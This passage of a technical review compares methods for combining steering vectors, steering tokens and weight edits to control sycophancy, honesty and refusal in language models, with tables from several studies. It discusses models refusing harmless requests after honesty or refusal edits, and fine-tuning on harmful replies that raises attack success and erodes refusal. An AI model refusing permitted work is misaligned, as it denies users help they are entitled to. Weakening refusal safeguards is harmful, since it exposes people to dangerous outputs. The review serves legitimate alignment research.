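| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, orthogonalized | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, orthogonalized with fixed targets | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Adding both vectors left the model much colder than before. The researchers attribute this to interference between the vectors, but the interaction for warmth is tiny:

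30.0 − 26.5 − 66.0 + 61.5 = −1.0

Nearly all the lost warmth comes from the sycophancy edit, which lowered warmth even when applied alone. The warmth vector on its own raised warmth by only 4.5 points, far too little to compensate.

To separate the traits, Ogasawara and colleagues write the relevant part of each activation as z₁u₁ + z₂u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the two steering vectors. They change the coordinates z₁ and z₂, then convert the result back to an activation. One version shifts each coordinate, and the other sets it to a target value, so an activation already at the target doesn't change. Both versions recovered about 12 points of warmth at the same level of sycophancy, but warmth was still well below its original level.

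The new coordinates alone can't explain this gain, because raising z₁ by 1 and converting back adds exactly u₁ to the activation, as ordinary steering would. The improvement in the version that shifts coordinates must come from something else, probably a change in how far it moves each trait.

### Steering tokens

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) append learned tokens to the prompt, one per behavior, rather than adding vectors inside the network. To train a token, they run the same frozen model twice, once with a written instruction such as "Answer in French" and once with the token in its place. They adjust the token until the two runs give similar output probabilities.

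They then freeze these tokens and train an "and" token to join pairs of behaviors. An extra term in the training objective pushes the "and" token to be perpendicular to the behavior tokens, so that it doesn't come to represent a behavior itself. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B satisfied every requirement in combinations that included a behavior not used to train the "and" token.

| Method | Two behaviors | Three behaviors |
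|---|---|---|
| Plain addition of vectors | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Tokens without "and" | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Written instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Tokens with "and" | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Tokens with "and" plus instructions | 76.3% | 62.9% |

The large gain over plain addition is not very informative, because the added vectors broke the model's output, and its replies scored 1.1 out of 5 for quality. The gain of about 5 points over written instructions is more informative, though it didn't hold in every model. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, tokens alone did slightly worse than instructions on pairs, while using both raised success from 67.8 to 76.3 percent.

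Token order still matters, since reordering the same three behaviors changed Qwen's success rate by up to 25.5 points on average. The behaviors tested, such as the response's language, word count or use of capital letters, were also easy to check automatically. Because the training copies how a model responds to a written instruction, a token for "don't be sycophantic" would probably fail wherever that instruction fails.

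### Honesty, refusal and sycophancy together

No experiment published in 2026 appears to steer honesty, refusal and sycophancy together in one model. Gurgurov and colleagues included truthfulness and refusal, but combined each only with languages and styles. Ghasemi and colleagues combined sycophancy with deception, but mainly to increase both, and they left out refusal. They raised one attribute while lowering another in only one test, which used conversational tones.

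*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) comes close to combining sycophancy and honesty steering. It steers models on TruthfulQA with one direction for yielding without good reason and another for changing an answer when the evidence supports it. It tests the directions in the residual stream, attention heads and neurons, with and without making them perpendicular, and describes the results as preliminary.

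An example with invented cosines shows what addition could do to the three behaviors. Suppose the vector for less sycophancy has a cosine of 0.2 with both the truth vector and the refusal vector, while the truth and refusal vectors have a cosine of −0.3. If all three have length one, the shifts are

- truth: 1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.9
- less sycophancy: 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4
- refusal: 1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.9

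The push against sycophancy would be 40 percent stronger than intended, which might make the model reject valid corrections. A developer could reduce it, but that would also reduce the shifts toward truth and refusal.

Refusal is the hardest of the three to include in a fixed sum because a refusal vector, unlike a language vector, can't be applied to every prompt without making the model decline harmless requests. Gates that respond to the activation are more promising, provided they are trained on both harmful and harmless requests, and on both users who are right and users who are wrong.

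## Combining several weight edits in one model

A developer can save edits in a model's weights to avoid running extra code with the model. Giving each edit its own weights, such as 32 attention heads for sycophancy and 32 others for refusal, prevents the edits from overwriting each other, but they can still interact.

### Why edits to separate weights can interact

Let L be the loss for one behavior, a number that falls as the model gets better at it. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes that two edits make to the weights. If the changes are small,

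L(both) ≈ L(none) + g·δ₁ + g·δ₂ + ½δ₁ᵀHδ₁ + ½δ₂ᵀHδ₂ + δ₁ᵀHδ₂

Here g is the gradient of L, and H is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient for each weight changes as any weight changes. If L measures refusal and δ₁ is a truthfulness edit, g·δ₁ is the first-order part of the cross-effect. The four-condition test subtracts the effects of the separate edits, leaving only the interaction, δ₁ᵀHδ₂.

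Edits that have no weights in common are perpendicular (δ₁·δ₂ = 0), but δ₁ᵀHδ₂ can still be nonzero because H links weights in one edit to weights in the other.

Suppose a score equals a × b, where a and b are weights that both start at 1. Raising either one alone to 2 adds 1 to the score. Raising both takes the score from 1 to 4, which adds 3 rather than the 2 expected from summing the separate effects. The extra 1 is the interaction between the edits, which occurs even though they change different weights.

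Such products arise in a network when one edited part reads the output of another. If an early matrix W₁ feeds a later matrix W₂, editing both gives

(W₂ + δ₂)(W₁ + δ₁)x = W₂W₁x + W₂δ₁x + δ₂W₁x + δ₂δ₁x

The last term appears only when both edits are present, and it is zero if the later edit doesn't read anything the earlier edit writes. Comparing what the earlier edit writes with what the later edit reads is therefore more useful than comparing lists of weights.

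Smaller edits should combine better, because making two edits half as large cuts their first-order effects in half but their interaction to a quarter. The Taylor expansion behind this estimate is only a local approximation, so it would miss sudden changes such as the steep loss of refusal that Mahmoud and colleagues found as they steered harder toward truthfulness.

### Measuring additivity in real models

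Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, trained separate copies of a model on tasks such as math, code and safe replies. They then added pairs of the resulting weight changes to the original model. For each pair, they predicted the merged model's next-token probabilities by summing the two changes' separate effects on the token scores. They expressed the prediction error as a percentage of the merged model's total shift from the original.

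In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with all weight changes scaled to the same size, combining a code change with a math change gave an error of 2.5 percent on code prompts, and combining it with a safety change gave 8.5 percent. Combining a code change with a random one gave 0.1 to 0.5 percent. The code and safety pair also had a larger error than the code and math pair in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and in Llama-3.1-8B.

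The result depended on the prompt. The safety pair's error exceeded the math pair's by 6.0 points on code prompts and 7.6 on general instructions, but by only 0.1 on math prompts. On a public set of code prompts, the difference was 6.9 points. Wrapping the same prompts in the training template reduced it to 0.3, while a chat template not used in training raised it to 12.5. A developer who tests a merged model only in its training format could therefore miss the problem.

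In a companion study, Zhu attributes the interference to the separate changes rather than to their interaction, so these percentages do not directly measure δ₁ᵀHδ₂. They do show that adding up separately measured effects predicts the combined effect less accurately for some pairs of edits than for others.

The angle between two weight changes poorly predicts which pairs will be hard to combine. Zhu and colleagues could not predict the errors for new pairs from simple measures of the weights. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) also found that perpendicular changes did not reliably combine better. The *PermDoRA* evidence is weak because the combined models answered only about 0.5 to 1.2 percent of the test questions correctly, so there was little performance to predict.

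### Joint training, sequential training and merging

A developer can combine weight edits in three ways:

- **Joint training** optimizes one model for all the behaviors at once.
- **Sequential training** installs one edit and then trains the next on top of it.
- **Merging** trains each edit on its own copy of the original model and adds up the weight changes.

The first edit changes the gradient from g to about g + Hδ₁. Joint and sequential training use the updated gradient, so they can respond to interactions between the edits. Merging can't, because each edit was trained without the other.

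Suppose a model's general caution is the product of two weights, a and b, which both start at 1. An honesty edit can change only a, a refusal edit can change only b, and each is trained to bring caution to 2. If the edits are trained separately, each raises its own weight to 2, and the merged model has a caution of 4. If they are trained in sequence, the first edit brings caution to 2 and the second changes nothing. Joint training can reach 2 by raising both weights to about 1.41.

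Sequential training has a different weakness, since nothing in the second round protects what the model learned in the first. Joint training isn't always safe either. In the SPIN experiments, fine-tuning on fairness and privacy data together lowered fairness in all four models.

The losses from merging tend to grow with the number of edits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes a 2023 experiment by Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues in which merging two edits kept 98.9 percent of the specialized models' performance. Merging the edits for all eight tasks kept 91.2 percent, while a single model trained jointly on those tasks reached 99.4 percent.

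*Audit Before You Merge* (2026) merged four adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell from 70.7 to 60.3 percent on grade-school math and from 62.8 to 44.5 percent on a coding test. Adding the adapters at half strength raised the scores to 70.5 and 56.1 percent. This fits the prediction that interactions shrink quickly as edits get smaller, but halving an adapter also reduces any damage it does by itself.

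### Merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared model merging to joint training on three goals close to those of the developer with three edits. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and updated all the weights. They trained five versions of each model, three for single goals and two for pairs of goals, and merged them with 12 existing methods and one of their own. For comparison, they trained one model on all the data, using three ways of choosing the mixture.

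The table shows the strongest data mixture and the researchers' own merging method. The honesty score comes from a hallucination test, so it mainly measures truthfulness. The safety score covers harmful requests, and the last column measures how well the model avoids refusing harmless ones. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | Training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety | Avoiding needless refusal |
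|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| | Honesty only | 59.0 | 54.7 | 92.2 | 22.0 |
| | Harmlessness only | 58.8 | 53.3 | 92.4 | 27.9 |
| | Mixed data | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| | Merged | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| | Honesty only | 40.6 | 65.2 | 84.0 | 60.8 |
| | Harmlessness only | 41.9 | 59.0 | 85.4 | 69.5 |
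| | Mixed data | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| | Merged | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other. Harmlessness training clearly lowered honesty in Mistral, by 3.2 points, but by only 0.2 in Llama. The conclusion that honesty training weakens harmlessness depends on averaging the last two columns into one harmlessness score. Honesty training improved safety in both models but made them refuse more harmless requests. Son and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models to admit ignorance.

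The researchers rank merging above data mixing because it gave the larger average improvement, 15.0 percent versus 10.2 percent in Llama and 3.4 percent versus 1.5 percent in Mistral. More than three-quarters of the Llama gain comes from the harmlessness score, which rose only because needless refusals fell. Safety fell slightly. A developer who cares most about harmful requests might prefer the model trained on mixed data.

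In Mistral, honesty training alone raised the honesty score from 62.2 to 65.2, but every merged model and every model trained on mixed data scored below the original 62.2. Merging can therefore improve the average while losing all of the gain from one edit.

### Order of application

Adding fixed weight changes to a model gives the same result in any order. Order matters when the second edit depends on the weights left by the first, as in sequential training or when a developer erases directions.

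Suppose two directions, r₁ and r₂, have a cosine of 0.5, and an activation has a component of 2 along r₂ once r₁ is erased. Erasing r₂ subtracts 2r₂, which gives the activation a component of −1 along r₁. Reversing the order would leave r₁ fully erased and r₂ partly restored. Erasing the plane that contains both directions would avoid the problem.

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 combinations of three kinds of intervention: editing facts, unlearning hazardous knowledge, and compressing the model. They did not test honesty, refusal or sycophancy. They measured order sensitivity as

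|score when A comes first − score when B comes first|

where each score runs from 0 to 1. The main experiments used Llama-3 8B.

The choice of method mattered as much as the choice of goals. One unlearning method, gradient difference, lowers the probability of unwanted answers while training the model to keep its other predictions. When the researchers combined it with fact editing, the order in which they applied the two changed the success of the edits by 0.40 to 0.67. Another unlearning method, representation misdirection, disturbs the model's activations on hazardous topics. With this method, the order changed the success of the edits by at most 0.01. Knowing that a developer is combining fact editing with unlearning therefore isn't enough to predict whether the order will matter.

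These effects often didn't show up on general benchmarks. Combining one editing method with one compression method gave an order sensitivity of 0.24 for edit success but 0.00 for MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Similarly, a normal MMLU score after a refusal edit would not show that an earlier sycophancy edit still worked.

### Looking for a separate safety subspace

If safety depended on its own set of directions in the weights, later edits could avoid them. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, three from the Qwen2.5 family and two Llama models.

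They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which companies have trained to be helpful and safe. For each weight matrix, they found the directions that account for most of this difference. With the top k directions as the columns of U, they could split any later weight change Δ into two parts:

part inside the subspace = UUᵀΔ

part outside the subspace = Δ − UUᵀΔ

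The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the aligned model on math problems and another on harmful replies. They kept only the part of each weight change that lay inside the subspace. The table shows the results when they kept half of the directions, with the first copy's math accuracy in percent followed by the second copy's harmfulness score from 1 to 5. The last column shows the results for random directions.

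| Model | Before fine-tuning | Full change | Top half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47 / 1.55 | 61 / 2.09 | 55 / 1.92 | 53 / 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 / 1.47 | 72 / 2.16 | 65 / 1.81 | 64 / 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 / 1.30 | 81 / 2.12 | 76 / 1.66 | 75 / 1.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 / 2.80 | 36 / 4.07 | 25 / 3.51 | 22 / 3.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 / 1.74 | 30 / 3.41 | 26 / 2.61 | 25 / 2.15 |

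The top directions preserved more of the math gain than random directions did, but also more of the rise in harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions carry general learning rather than safety alone. But the advantage over random directions was usually larger for harm. In Llama-2-7B, the top half preserved 52 percent of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 25 percent for random directions. For math, the figures were 60 and 50 percent. The math accuracies are rounded, so the comparison is rough, but the top directions may be somewhat more relevant to safety than the researchers conclude.

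In a more practical test, the researchers fine-tuned on a mixture of 80 percent math and 20 percent harmful replies, then removed the part of the weight change that lay inside the subspace. Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions lowered math accuracy more than removing random ones did, without reducing harmfulness any faster. This filtering can make a model safer, but mainly by undoing some of what it learned during fine-tuning.

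They also compared the main directions of different weight changes, in case safety occupied a subspace other than the one they had tested. In every layer of every model, the changes from harmful training overlapped more with those from math training than with those from alignment. Results were similar for a model they aligned with DPO.

These results need not contradict the success of Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. A direction can control refusal in one version of a model without being used only for safety, and it may lose its effect after further training. Measuring the overlap between large subspaces could also miss a single important direction. If two 200-dimensional subspaces share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, their overlap is only 0.005. The results are therefore strong evidence against a large, separate safety subspace, but weaker evidence against a few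 directions that matter for refusal in a given model.

### Fine-tuning with protected refusal features

Mahmoud and colleagues try to protect refusal by keeping updates away from SAE features linked to it. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the attention heads that contribute to both refusal and hallucination, and train an SAE on the outputs of attention heads.
2. Use gradients to find the features that matter most for refusals of about 200 harmful prompts, and those that matter most for 500 wrong answers to commonsense questions.
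3. Discard features that appear on both lists, then use the remaining refusal features to define a subspace S.
4. Fine-tune the model, removing the part of each gradient that lies in S.

The last step replaces the gradient g with

g⊥ = g − Π(g)

where Π(g) is the part of g inside S.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were fine-tuned on commonsense questions. In a second experiment, 10 percent harmful instructions with harmful replies were mixed in. The table compares ordinary LoRA with the protected version, with all figures in percent. Task accuracy is an average over seven tests, and a lower attack success rate (ASR) is safer.

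| Model | Training data | Method | Task accuracy | ASR on AdvBench | ASR on StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Harmless | LoRA | 76.4 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| | | Protected | 75.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| | Partly harmful | LoRA | 75.4 | 55.2 | 57.5 |
| | | Protected | 73.6 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless | LoRA | 76.1 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| | | Protected | 74.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| | Partly harmful | LoRA | 76.2 | 14.0 | 30.0 |
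| | | Protected | 74.6 | 0.0 | 3.5 |

Protection prevented most of the loss of refusal but lowered task accuracy by 1.3 to 2.1 points. A control in which the researchers protected randomly chosen features supports their choice of features. After training on the partly harmful data, Llama's attack success rate on AdvBench was 40.0 percent with the random features protected, compared with 4.0 percent with the selected ones. Qwen's was 12.9 percent, compared with zero.

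The method can work even if refusal shares its subspace with other behaviors, as long as preserving some features keeps refusal working. If a model has several ways to refuse, protecting one of them may be enough. The results of Ponkshe and colleagues suggest that the method should reduce usefulness, and it did, but only slightly on these tasks. The loss might be larger for an edit that depends on the protected features, such as one meant to reduce needless refusals.

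Blocking weight updates along the protected directions S doesn't hold the activations along them constant. If s is one of these directions and W is a matrix that writes along it, the method can preserve sᵀW, but the output along s is sᵀWx, which also depends on the input x. An edit in an earlier layer can change x and so weaken the refusal signal. Training also used the AdamW optimizer, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so the final update may no longer be perpendicular to S.

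The experiments also leave the original trade-off largely untested, because they fine-tuned the models on commonsense questions rather than on truthfulness. The protected Llama model's TruthfulQA score rose from 34.8 to 36.5 percent after training on harmless data, a gain that could be noise. To test the trade-off directly, researchers could repeat the training that increased truthfulness and weakened refusal, but with the refusal features protected.

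### Orthogonal gradient projection

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to be safer while trying to preserve its helpfulness and truthfulness. They calculate which weight changes would currently affect these abilities, rather than looking for features.

They use a small set of examples for each ability, typically 100 to 200. The loss on each set has a gradient, and the method turns these gradients into perpendicular vectors of length one, the columns of U. It then changes the safety gradient g to

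g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

For example, if the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the only protected direction is (1, 0), the update uses (0, 4), which leaves the protected loss unchanged to first order. Of all the directions that do this, it reduces the safety loss fastest.

The table shows results after two rounds of safety training, first on example replies and then with DPO. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, SimpleQA measures factual accuracy, and IFEval measures how well the model follows instructions. Higher scores are better throughout.

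| Model | Safety training | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 56.6 | 15.8 | 1.9 | 67.3 |
| | Ordinary | 99.9 | 59.4 | 0.3 | 43.3 |
| | Projected | 94.5 | 45.8 | 3.3 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 3.3 | 64.3 |
| | Ordinary | 95.5 | 65.8 | 0.5 | 51.9 |
| | Projected | 97.1 | 63.6 | 3.0 | 64.0 |

In Qwen, projection preserved nearly all of the abilities that ordinary safety training weakened, and reduced safety only slightly. In Llama, it reduced safety by 5 points on StrongReject and 14 on WildChat. The fall in SimpleQA scores after ordinary safety training may come partly from models declining to answer, as it did when Son and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests.

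Each ability seems to need its own protected direction. In a test with DPO alone on Qwen, protecting only helpfulness gave a SimpleQA score of 1.9, close to the 1.6 from ordinary training. Protecting only truthfulness gave 3.2, almost the original model's 3.3.

The method also has to keep recalculating these directions. The SimpleQA score was 3.4 when Sun and colleagues updated them every five steps, but only 1.5, no better than without protection, when they computed them once. The second-order argument may explain the difference, because after a weight change δ, the gradient of the protected loss becomes roughly g + Hδ, so a direction that was safe at the start may not be safe later. The refusal subspace in the SAE-guided method stays fixed throughout training, so it could become outdated in the same way during a longer or stronger edit.

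Orthogonal gradient projection depends less on there being a separate safety subspace, because it needs only the current gradients of the losses it protects. But it can't remove a real conflict between goals. If the cosine between the safety gradient and a single protected gradient is c, the safety loss falls at 1 − c² times its usual rate for the same step size, which is 64 percent at a cosine of 0.6. At a cosine of 1, the projected gradient is zero, so the model doesn't learn from the step.

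Sun and colleagues used their method to protect general abilities during safety training. In principle, a developer could also use it to protect refusal and truthfulness while training against sycophancy, but it is unknown whether this would work.

### Pinpoint tuning for more than one behavior

None of these experiments used pinpoint tuning on two or three safety behaviors in one model. Yang and colleagues come closest in their choice of goals, but they trained the full network and did not measure sycophancy.

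Llama-2-13B Chat would be a practical model for such a test, since Chen and colleagues have already ranked its heads for sycophancy. Randomly chosen heads gave about four-fifths of the benefit of the best ones, so researchers could probably choose separate heads for refusal without weakening the sycophancy edit much. They could then train the two sets together, one after the other, and separately with the edits merged afterward, and measure both behaviors under each method.

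Placing the two sets of heads in the same layers and then in different layers would also help to locate any interaction. Heads in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs, so any interaction between them must arise in later layers. If the merged edits interact only when one set comes before the other, the later heads are probably using the earlier heads' outputs, and moving one set could solve the problem. If the edits interact just as strongly when both sets are in the same layers, the two behaviors probably affect each other in later layers, and separating the heads won't be enough.
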